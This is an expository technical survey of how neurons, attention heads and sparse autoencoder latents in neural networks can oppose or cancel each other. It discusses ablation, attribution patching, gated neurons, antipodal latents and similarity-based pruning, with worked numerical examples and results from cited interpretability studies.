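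Effects can also cancel across inputs. If a unit raises the score by 5 on one prompt and lowers it by 5 on another, its average effect is zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *AtP*, where they look for a fast way to find the important parts of language models. Activation patching is slow because it replaces one unit's activation with its value on another prompt and then runs the model again. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results for all the units at once. To reduce the risk of cancellation, they take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompts.

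They found that the estimate sometimes misses important units because of another kind of cancellation, between two effects of a single unit. A unit in a language model can affect the output directly, and indirectly by changing later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the unit seems a tenth as important as it is.

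Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the sizes of the results. They tested it on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, using prompts about cities and their countries. Among the three neurons whose estimates improved most, the direct effect was 5.35 times the total effect in one and 12.2 times in another, which fits the explanation that indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so its cancellation must have had another source. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation depends on the prompt.

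GradDrop still scores one unit at a time, so it would give A and B large scores without showing that they cancel. But the two kinds of cancellation are related, because an opposed unit in a later layer can produce the indirect effect. Suppose B is in a later layer than A and copies its activation. Ablating A then turns off B too, so the score falls by only 1. Ablating B alone still raises it by 9. Ablation made A look ten times as important when the units were in the same layer, although A's write weight is the same in both cases.

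### What happens when both units are ablated

If two units cancel, ablating both should do less harm than the single ablations suggest. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) reported pairs for which ablating both did more harm than the single ablations suggested. They trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits. It had two hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU units, without biases, and classified 94.6% of the test images correctly.

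They first ablated the 20 units of the first hidden layer one at a time. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points without unit 12 and by 11.6 points without unit 19, mostly because of errors on the digit 1. Removing any one of four other units hardly changed accuracy. They then ablated units in pairs, looking for cases where the damage exceeded the sum of the damage from the two single ablations. Units 4 and 16 showed the largest excess. The network misclassified more than half of the 6s when units 12 and 19 were both missing, but got them right when either one remained.

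This pattern suggests that the units act as backups for each other. The table compares such a pair with A and B. Each number is the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the other answers, so the network is right when the number is positive.

| Pair | Rest of the network | Lead with both units | Without one | Without the other | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup units, +2 and +2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
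| Cancelling pair, +10 and −9 | 5 | 6 | −4 | 15 | 5 |

The network can lose either backup unit but not both. In the cancelling pair, losing one unit can cause an error that losing both would not.

This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Let L be the correct answer's lead with both units present, and let p and q be their contributions to it. If the network is right when either unit is removed alone but wrong when both are removed, then L − p and L − q are positive, and L − p − q is negative. Subtracting q from L − p turns a positive number into a negative one, so q must be positive. The same reasoning applies to p, so both units support the correct answer. The proof assumes that contributions add up, which is only approximately true in Meyes and colleagues' network because the units act through a second hidden layer.

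Meyes and colleagues conclude that such units represent the same features redundantly. But two units that detect different parts of a 6 could also make up for each other's absence, so the result doesn't prove redundancy. The study also found that ablating two units together could improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Ablating units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points for the single ablations. Both units probably pushed some of the 5s towards the same wrong answers, so removing only one often didn't correct them. The search was for effects larger than the sum, so it wasn't designed to find cancelling pairs and doesn't show how many of the network's 190 possible pairs cancelled.

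Backup units also occur in language models. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, studied six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They measured damage by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation, which is zero if the predictions are identical. With nearly all the other hidden units in the same six layers switched off, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of the six neurons as well left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so testing them singly would have suggested that none of them mattered. But removing a particular two together raised it to 0.65, removing a third as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56.

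In the same experiments, when Shilov and colleagues removed only the six neurons from the complete model, the median divergence was 4.99. When they also removed more than 86,000 other hidden units in those layers, it was 3.15. The larger ablation did less damage, as we would expect if some of the other units counteract the six, but a difference between two medians is weak evidence of this.

Some backups become active only when the main component fails, which can reverse a ranking of components by importance. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the language model GPT-2. The task is to complete sentences like "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with the right name. Several attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another, copy the name to the end. Other heads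 take over if these are disabled. The heads are scored by how much of the correct name's advantage disappears when other values replace their activations. The main heads score only 0.14, because the backups make up for their loss, while the backups score 0.74. Holding later components at their original values prevents this compensation, and the main heads then score 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Ablating one unit at a time can therefore exaggerate the importance of units that cancel each other out. It can also understate the importance of units that back each other up, but that problem doesn't come from opposed pairs. None of these experiments measured how often the exaggeration happens.

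### Images that excite and inhibit a unit at once

Another way to find opposition is to look at the unit that receives the opposing contributions. A unit that receives +10 and −9 has an activation of 1, the same as one that receives only +1. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha et al., 2024) separates these cases by looking for images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time.

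The more obvious approach, looking at the images that inhibit a unit most, has two problems. With ReLU, it makes no difference to the network how far below zero an image pushes a unit, and the images are also hard to make sense of. In an experiment with InceptionV1, Hamblin and colleagues showed people six images that strongly excited a feature and asked them to pick out, from nine others, the one that inhibited it most. People could learn to do this for the first layer, where the inhibiting images look roughly like the exciting ones with their colours reversed, but not for later layers.

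An image is tense for a unit if the unit's total excitation, E⁺, and total inhibition, E⁻, are both large. To measure these, Hamblin and colleagues multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the unit's gradient with respect to that activation. They add up the positive products to get E⁺ and the sizes of the negative products to get E⁻. The unit's activation before ReLU should then be close to E⁺ − E⁻. They checked this for 20 outputs in each of several image classifiers and found a nearly perfect correlation when they computed E⁺ and E⁻ from most layers, but not when they computed them from the pixels.

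Hamblin and colleagues applied the method to a unit in InceptionV1 that detects curves. Curves in one orientation excited it, and curves in the opposite orientation inhibited it. In some tense images, an exciting curve and an inhibiting curve appeared in different places, so the role of the inhibition was clear. It lowers the unit's response to shapes that contain a wrong curve as well as the right one. In other tense images, excitation and inhibition came from the same place through different channels, and it was harder to see what in the image caused each. For these images, they generated versions that exaggerated only the excitation or only the inhibition.

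The method's main weakness is that overlapping features produce the same pattern. Hamblin and colleagues showed this by repeating Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value experiment with six inputs. With 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output. With 10, 8 or 6, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects roughly cancelled. In networks that computed exclusive-or, some of the tension was necessary even with ample capacity, because the two-unit solution relies on it. A tense image can therefore indicate either a useful comparison or interference that the network is suppressing.

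InceptionV1 has no known correct computation to compare against, so Hamblin and colleagues used an indirect test. If tension comes from a unit's own task, different units should have different tense images. For 20 units in each layer, they collected the images with the largest attributions and counted how many were distinct. In the deeper layers, many units shared the same images, although the images that activated them most were almost all different. They take the shared images as a sign of overlapping features. There may be a simpler explanation, since an image that produces large activations throughout the earlier layer would give large attributions to many units whether or not their features overlapped.

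### Reading the pair as one unit

One could reply that opposed pairs are a problem only until someone finds them. Once we know that A and B belong together, we can describe their average and their difference, much as the next layer decodes a sum-and-difference code. We would quickly find the puppies by studying photographs where a − b is large. If the difference is always zero, one description covers both units.

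This answers the argument only when the pairs are known, and finding them is difficult. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units in each layer, or about 103 million possible pairs per layer. The units that belong together may also be in different layers or form groups larger than two.

Shilov and colleagues show that groups of neurons can be found automatically. For each of 10 million prompts, they recorded the five neurons in each layer with the largest absolute attributions. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance and divided the resulting graph into groups. Then they tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction substantially but removing nearly all the other hidden units in the same layers did not.

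A search like this could find A and B, because both have large attributions on the same inputs. If their joint effect is small, removing them changes little, and the pair would fail the tests. If the difference between the units matters to the prediction, the pair can pass as a group. The neurons in a group are not always interchangeable. In one group that copied words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

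The search found thousands of groups for tasks ranging from grammar to multiplication. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. On the remaining prompts, the relevant groups may be too large or the search may have missed them. Each run assigned a neuron to only one group, which is a poor fit for neurons that combine with different neurons on different inputs.

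### Whether opposition is common enough to matter

A stronger reply is that opposition might be too rare or too weak to matter in large models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. Many researchers had assumed that individual neurons were a poor basis for describing circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. They had turned to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few active elements. Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons a circuit needs.

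Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured the preference as the difference between the two logits, m. After scoring every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences, they took the highest-scoring ones as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs. They used two measures:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m for the whole model − m with nothing),

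completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m for the whole model − m with nothing).

"With nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average activation, and "with only the circuit" means that only the neurons outside the circuit are set to their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it preserves the whole preference, and a completeness of 0, because none of the preference remains without it.

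About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, and circuits made from sparse autoencoder elements were no smaller for the same quality. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used each layer's summed output instead of its hidden units' activations. Circuits built from the summed outputs had to be about 100 times larger. The scoring method also mattered, and Arora and colleagues got the best results with relevance patching, which holds some of the model's nonlinear steps fixed while computing the gradients.

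They also found neurons that make sense individually. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they traced a circuit of 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's answer in the expected way. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. Neurons like this one are good evidence against the claim that single units are generally meaningless.

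The agreement results are less informative about opposed pairs, because the two measures test the circuit as a whole. Suppose again that A and B have average activations of 0.5. On a dog photograph, the pair adds 1 to the score if both units are in the circuit and 0.5 if neither is. If only A is in the circuit, the pair adds 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, and if only B is, the pair adds 5 − 9 = −4. High faithfulness is therefore some evidence that the selection didn't split many strong pairs. But a small, faithful circuit can still contain whole opposed pairs. Checking for them would require ablating the circuit's neurons singly and in pairs and comparing the results.

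Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to group them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which uses relevance patching to study the same kind of agreement, treats a neuron's high score as a hypothesis and follows up with interventions. One intervention changes a neuron's activation and measures the downstream effect, first normally and then with the neuron's path through a particular attention head held fixed. If the effect is smaller the second time, some of it passed through that head.

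Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results also suggest that interactions may matter less than the argument implies. They ranked attention heads in three language models on five tasks and measured how much performance each model lost when they disabled its top-ranked heads. On a scale where 1 is the effect of disabling every head, ranking heads by the size of their individual effects scored 0.56 on average. Keeping the sign, so that heads working against the correct answer came last, raised this to 0.64. A method that scored heads in groups, with one setting per model, reached 0.65. In the example of A and B, keeping the sign would be enough to stop B from ranking next to A, but A would still rank first with a score of 10. The comparison covers only attention heads, which are far fewer than hidden units, so it may underestimate how much interactions matter among hidden units.

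## Opposed units in language models and sparse autoencoders

Every layer of a language model reads from a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. A neuron's read weights and write weights therefore have the same length, so we can compare them with each other and with those of other neurons. A single neuron can write against the direction it reads, which is easy to confuse with the opposition between two neurons in an opposed pair.

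Suppose the stream contains (4, 0), and a ReLU neuron reads the first number with a weight of 1 and has write weights (−0.5, 0). Its activation is 4, so it adds (−2, 0) to the stream and halves the number it read, without help from any other neuron. Two neurons can also cancel each other completely if both read the first number with the same weight and their write weights are (0, 1) and (0, −1), even though each neuron's read and write weights are at right angles. Finding both cases requires separate searches for self-opposing neurons and for opposed pairs within a layer.

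A self-opposing neuron and a neuron in an earlier layer can look like a cancelling pair. If the earlier neuron wrote the 4, the self-opposing neuron cancels half of it. But the self-opposing neuron would do the same wherever the 4 came from, so it opposes a direction rather than a particular neuron.

### The free sign of gated neurons

Many current language models use gated neurons, which have two sets of read weights. Each neuron adds

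σ(g·x)(u·x)v

to the stream, where x is the neuron's input, g the gate weights, u the input weights and v the write weights. A common choice for σ is Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. At z = −1, for example, it is −0.27. The neuron's activation, σ(g·x)(u·x), can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. If the gate value is 0.5, u·x is 2 and v is (1, −3), the neuron adds (1, −3). With −u and −v, it adds 0.5 × (−2) × (−1, 3), which is also (1, −3). Opposite write weights alone therefore don't show that two gated neurons oppose each other. We have to use the product cos(u₁, u₂)·cos(v₁, v₂), which these reversals don't change. If two neurons have the same gate weights, a product near 1 means that they reinforce each other and a product near −1 means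 that they tend to cancel. Tanh units follow the same sign rule, but here it holds for any function σ.

Flipping the sign of the gate weights changes the neuron's output in a way that flipping other signs cannot undo, because Swish(−z) is neither Swish(z) nor −Swish(z). Like ReLU, Swish satisfies Swish(z) − Swish(−z) = z. If two neurons have opposite gate weights, the same input weights and opposite write weights, their outputs therefore sum to exactly (g·x)(u·x)v, which contains a product of two weighted sums that neither neuron computes alone.

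*What Survives the Reset* (2026) gives an example of the free sign in a trained model. In the 2,688 gated neurons of the model's first layer, the cosine between gate and input weights was negative as often as positive, as expected if the sign is arbitrary. Neurons with a higher cosine had higher average activations, and their write weights had a larger component along one particular direction. A negative activation multiplied by a negative component gives a positive contribution, so 2,080 of the neurons pushed the constant part of the layer's output the same way. The other 608 contributed only 2% of it. Someone who compared only the write weights would have found two opposing groups, even though most of the neurons pushed the output in the same direction.

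A gated neuron's negative activations deserve as much attention as its positive ones, because the sign is arbitrary. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of g·x and u·x. In one example, from the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B, a neuron's write weights (v) point towards the word "again", while its gate weights (g) and input weights (u) both point away from it. In the same researchers' earlier description of this neuron, the write weights point away from "again", and the gate and input weights have a cosine of −0.72. The two descriptions are equivalent, because reversing the signs of both u and v turns one into the other.

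Because the neuron's gate and input weights are similar, its activation should usually be positive. But on about 20 million tokens of text, g·x was positive and u·x negative in 67.7% of cases, so the neuron mostly pushed "again" down. The strongest of these cases came before words like "meanwhile" and "instead". In another 17.3% of cases, both g·x and u·x were negative, and the strongest of those came where "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once". The gate value is then slightly negative, so its product with u·x is positive and the neuron promotes "again", even though its weights mark it as a neuron that opposes its own input. For example, if g·x and u·x are both −1, the activation is 0.27.

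### Neurons that write against what they read

The cosine between u and v keeps its sign when both vectors are reversed, so it can be used to tell whether a gated neuron strengthens or weakens the direction it detects. In an earlier comparison of 12 language models, Gerstner and Schütze found that the median cosine peaks in the early-middle layers and falls below zero towards the end. This means that strengthening neurons dominate the early-middle layers and weakening neurons become more common later.

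In one Llama model, a quarter of all neurons had write weights clearly aligned with or opposed to a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reached half. More than 80% of these neurons wrote roughly along their input weights, while their gate responded to a different direction. The cosines between read and write weights were seldom close to 1 or −1, so most of these neurons add something related to what they detect instead of copying or deleting it. The researchers suggest that the earlier layers enrich concepts with related information and the last layers remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word, but they did not test this by ablation in that study.

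In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) found a nearly opposite trend in models with ordinary, ungated neurons. They trained models of 29 million, 124 million and 405 million parameters, using three random initializations for each size. For every neuron, they averaged the gradient of its activation with respect to the residual stream over many inputs, then took the dot product of that average with the neuron's write weights. A negative result means that when a small change to the stream increases the neuron's activation, the neuron's output opposes that change.

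In the largest models, 83.2% of the neurons had an opposing effect, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons in each layer with the largest absolute scores, the share was 98.5%. Oh and colleagues also compared read and write weights directly in models with 4 to 12 layers. Opposition was strongest just before the middle of the network, and strengthening neurons became common only in the second half, where they made up a quarter to a half of each layer.

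The disagreement may come from the type of neuron, but it may also come from the measure. If a gated neuron's gate weights g are at right angles to its write weights v, the relevant part of its gradient is σ(g·x)u, where u is its input weights. When the gate is closed, σ(g·x) is slightly negative, so raising u·x lowers the activation. A neuron whose u and v point the same way then strengthens its direction when the gate is open but slightly weakens it the rest of the time. Gerstner and Schütze found that in OLMo-7B, neurons with a higher cosine between input and write weights have open gates less often, which fits this explanation. In the first layers of OLMo-1B, Oh and colleagues found that the weights suggest strengthening while the average gradient shows weakening. For the ungated models of 124 million and 405 million parameters, the two measures gave the same sign for 96% to 99% of neurons.

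Chance doesn't explain the match between read and write weights. Oh and colleagues shuffled the write weights among the neurons of each layer 999 times, and no shuffle matched the read weights as closely as the trained arrangement did. In published checkpoints of GPT-2, the strongest neurons in the interior layers became self-opposing within a few hundred training steps, though the effect was then only a few percent of its final strength. Text with its words in random order didn't produce the pattern among the strongest neurons.

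Oh and colleagues also shuffled the write weights partway through training. As training continued, each neuron's write weights turned back towards those it had in an undisturbed run, while its read weights hardly moved. After the three earliest shuffles, the loss recovered fully, even though the write weights reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the undisturbed ones. So training reliably produces this arrangement, but a model can perform equally well with a different one.

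Self-opposing neurons do more than undo useless activity. About seven in ten neurons in the largest models made a contribution that opposed their own read direction, had little direct effect on the logits and reached the read weights of later layers. Only one neuron in twelve clearly moved the logits, and most of those were in the last quarter of the network. When Oh and colleagues reversed the write weights of the self-opposing neurons, the model's predictions shifted towards common words. Why training favours self-opposition is still unknown.

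### Neurons that oppose other neurons

Language models also contain neurons that promote certain tokens and neurons that suppress them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports many of both in the late layers of GPT-2. Each one affects a set of related tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. One neuron lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. The suppressing neurons are typically in later layers than the promoting ones.

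If one neuron promotes the tokens that another suppresses, their write weights are opposed, but they only form a cancelling pair if they are active together. They wouldn't cancel if, for example, one promoted years after a phrase like "born in" and the other suppressed them after "page". Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons' activations over 100 million tokens to find out whether separately trained models contain the same neurons. They looked for each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model, and found a close match for 1% to 5% of neurons. Their search didn't cover negative correlations or pairs within a single model, so it doesn't show how many neurons are opposed. None of the studies discussed here provides a count of opposed pairs of neurons in a language model.

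There is better evidence that particular units oppose each other. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models to judge whether statements were true. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail and had opposite answers. One or two neurons in each model, which the paper calls the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

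Ahmad and colleagues then varied the core's signal gradually. On their scale, λ = 1 leaves the core's activation as it is, λ = 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, and λ = −1 gives it the value for the partner statement. Within this range, the contributions of later units to the correct verdict were close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

For example, a unit whose own contribution is 0.5 and whose γ is −2 contributes −1.5 in the intact model, 0.5 when the core's signal is missing and 2.5 when that signal is reversed. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. Ablating the core makes a counterweight seem to start compensating for the loss, although its response to the core hasn't changed. The dog detector B behaves the same way when it is in a later layer than A and copies it.

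The lines, fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1, predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Of 81 later units, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays, and 13 showed no reliable slope. These units include single neurons, combinations of neurons, and attention components. Ahmad and colleagues chose them because their write weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights can't be generalized to whole models.

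The magnitude of γ was larger for units whose read weights aligned better with the core's write weights, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. We would expect this if these units read the core's output directly. The alignment predicts how strongly a unit responds, but not whether it opposes the core or passes on the core's signal.

### Why sparse autoencoders learn opposed pairs

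A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations x in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each number in f is the activation of one latent. The latent's read weights, or encoder direction, are a row of W_enc, and its write weights, or decoder direction, are a column of W_dec. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most latents at zero.

In the usual sparse autoencoder designs, latents can't be negative, so a latent can only add its decoder direction, not subtract it. To represent a quantity that can be positive or negative along a direction d, the autoencoder can use two latents with decoder directions d and −d, just as two ReLU units can represent a signed quantity. A single latent with a large bias could also represent this quantity, but it would be active on every token, while the pair needs only one active latent at a time.

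Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked for these pairs in autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. They gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = the largest value, over all other latents j, of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)·cos(dᵢ, dⱼ),

where e is a latent's encoder direction and d its decoder direction. If the cosines with some other latent are −0.95 and −0.98, the score is at least 0.93. If only one of the two directions is opposite, the product is negative. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, because both of their cosines are positive, so the score alone doesn't establish opposition. Sun and colleagues checked the individual cosines and found that scores approached 1 only when both were close to −1.

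The score rose strongly with how often a latent was active. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had scores above 0.9. They found the same trend in both language models, with two types of autoencoder and in several layers. This makes sense if the pairs represent signed quantities that are always present. A quantity that is positive on half of the tokens and negative on the other half would keep each latent active on up to half of them.

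### Whether the pairs are real signals

Dense latents are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and some researchers had tried to remove them by adding penalties to the training objective. Sun and colleagues tested whether autoencoder training creates these latents or they reflect something in the language model. They removed the subspace spanned by an autoencoder's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, dense latents still appeared. The results were similar for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

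So the dense latents depend on a particular part of the activations and aren't something the autoencoder would produce from any data. The test is weaker evidence about the individual pairs. Suppose two signed quantities, f₁ and f₂, are active on nearly every token. An autoencoder could devote one pair of latents to f₁ and another to f₂, or one pair to f₁ + f₂ and another to f₁ − f₂. Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, and sparsity does little to favor either, since both use two active latents at a time. Removing the whole subspace eliminates the dense latents in either case, so the test can't show which version the autoencoder learned. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents may span the same space as the model's real directions without lining up with them.

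Some pairs in the middle layers seem to track the current topic. Within a text, one latent is active over a long stretch, and its opposite often becomes active instead when the topic changes. A pair in layer 12 switched between facts about casinos and a search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. This suggests that the direction separates the topics of a particular text without representing any fixed topic. If so, a label based on the strongest examples from many texts would fail to describe what either latent does.

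To test this idea, Sun and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B continue texts of at least 400 tokens. They removed the pair's directions from the activations and added back one latent's direction at twice the strength it had reached in that text. Another language model then judged whether the continuation was more like passages that activate one latent or the other, or whether this was unclear. Of the verdicts that changed with steering, 76.5% changed in the intended direction for one pair in layer 12, and 81.5% did for one in layer 13. If the changes were unrelated to the steering, about half would presumably go in the intended direction.

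The judge's uncertainty also supports the idea. For the 11 most successful pairs, its verdict was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw passages from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the passages came from other texts. The steering therefore brought back content specific to the text. But Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out that each direction has one abstract meaning that neither they nor the judge recognized, and the figures cover only the best pairs.

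They found a clearer function for a pair in layer 25. Its combined activation closely tracks the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. The pair lies largely in directions that have little direct effect on any token's logit, but it can still affect the predictions through the model's final normalization, which rescales the whole stream to a standard size. When the value in one of these directions is large, normalization scales down everything else, so all the logits shrink. With only two tokens, for example, shrinking their logits from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1 lowers the probability of the likelier token from 88% to 73%.

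Ablating the pair lowered the entropy, as this mechanism predicts, and the effect became much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the normalization fixed. This is the best evidence that an opposed pair of latents represents a real signal, because the experiment tests a specific mechanism. The topic pairs have a causal effect, but their meaning is less certain. Sun and colleagues found no explanation for more than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are a noisy mixture of rarer features. Their results support the paper's title well as a claim that dense latents reflect the model's activations, but they don't establish that every opposed pair is itself a feature.

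### Latents that can be negative

If two opposed latents represent the two halves of one line, a single latent that can be positive or negative should be able to replace both. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) propose a small change to a common type of autoencoder, TopK, which keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK instead keeps the k outputs with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. For example, if the outputs are (3, −5, 1, −2) and k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5.

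Zhu and colleagues derive both rules from the problem of finding the code with at most k nonzero entries that is closest to the encoder's outputs. Requiring the entries to be nonnegative gives TopK, and dropping that requirement gives AbsTopK. In one of their examples, a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

They compared the methods on four language models. AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately at most levels of sparsity and did better on a set of seven probing and steering tasks. They also steered two of the models towards safer answers and measured how much general knowledge the models lost. The table gives results for layer 18 of Qwen3-4B and layer 16 of Gemma2-2B, with safety measured by HarmBench and knowledge by MMLU. Higher is better for both. The difference-in-means method finds a direction by subtracting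 the average activation of one labelled set of examples from that of another.

| Steering method | Qwen safety | Qwen knowledge | Gemma safety | Gemma knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 52.2 |
| TopK | 78.2 | 75.2 | 70.2 | 48.5 |
| JumpReLU | 79.1 | 75.0 | 69.8 | 48.2 |
| AbsTopK | 81.3 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 51.0 |
| Difference in means | 80.6 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK did better than TopK and JumpReLU, an autoencoder that keeps every output above a threshold, although most of the differences were small. It roughly matched difference in means without needing labels for the concept during training. Its clearest advantage was in Gemma's general knowledge score, which fell by 1.2 points with AbsTopK and by 3.7 with TopK.

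Later work has only partly confirmed the advantage. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that switching from TopK to AbsTopK cut reconstruction error by around 30% to 40% on synthetic data, but made reconstruction worse on the activations of a language model and a vision model. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results. AbsTopK's dictionaries (the sets of decoder directions) were more stable in both models, which helps anyone trying to interpret them. The paper also notes that signed latents effectively double a dictionary's capacity for the same number of parameters, so a comparison at equal size favours AbsTopK somewhat.

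A signed latent is easier to interpret than a pair of nonnegative latents only if its two ends represent related concepts, such as "man" and "woman". The ends can also represent unrelated features, as in the antipodal pairs of superposition. With two nonnegative latents, each of these features can have its own label. A signed latent would merge them into one polysemantic unit, even if it reconstructed the activations just as well. We can't use reconstruction error to decide which description is better, because it doesn't depend on whether the two ends are related.

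With gated neurons, splitting by sign can be the better choice. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each gated neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative, with write weights v and −v. When the gate is wide open, the activation is close to (g·x)(u·x). A large positive activation then requires g·x and u·x to both be large and positive, so the positive feature responds to inputs along u + g. A large negative activation requires a positive g·x and a negative u·x, so the negative feature responds to inputs along g − u.

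Transcoders, whose latents are also nonnegative, often learn the same split. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with the roughly 262,000 features of a transcoder. Neurons with any matching features had a median of two, typically one for each sign. The two features have opposite decoder directions, but their encoder directions are roughly perpendicular, because u + g and g − u are nearly perpendicular when u and g have similar lengths. The decoder cosine is therefore −1 and the encoder cosine is about 0, so the pair adds almost nothing to the antipodality score, even though both features come from a single neuron.

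## Finding opposed pairs by similarity

Most searches for opposed pairs give every pair of units a similarity score and pick out the extreme ones. Gedeon and Harris's distinctiveness measure uses activations alone. It subtracts 0.5 from each sigmoid activation, then takes the angle between two units' vectors of activations. A pair is similar below 15° and complementary at 165° or more, which correspond to cosines of about 0.966 and −0.966. Take four units and four patterns:

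| Pattern | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

After the subtraction, A is (0.4, 0.3, −0.3, −0.4) and C is (−0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4). Their dot product is −0.47 and their lengths are √0.5 and √0.45, so the cosine is −0.991. The six pairs come out as follows:

| Pair | Cosine | Angle | Verdict |
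|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.991 | 8° | similar |
| A, C | −0.991 | 172° | complementary |
| B, C | −0.978 | 168° | complementary |
| A, D | 0.141 | 82° | neither |
| B, D | 0.224 | 77° | neither |
| C, D | −0.224 | 103° | neither |

Without the subtraction, the angle between A and C would be 70°, and they would look mildly alike.

Even a pair that passes the test doesn't cancel exactly. If two vectors of equal length are 165° apart, their sum is 2cos(82.5°) = 0.26 times the length of either one. So with equal write weights, a pair at the cutoff still contributes about a quarter of what one unit would alone.

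The order in which we merge and remove units also matters, as Xu (2018) points out in *Hidden Neurons Reduction Practice on Classification Tasks*. If we merge A and B and then remove A and C as a complementary pair, only D remains, whereas removing A and C first leaves B and D. When the write weights are equal, removing the pair first is better, because merging doubles A's write weight and C can then cancel only half of it.

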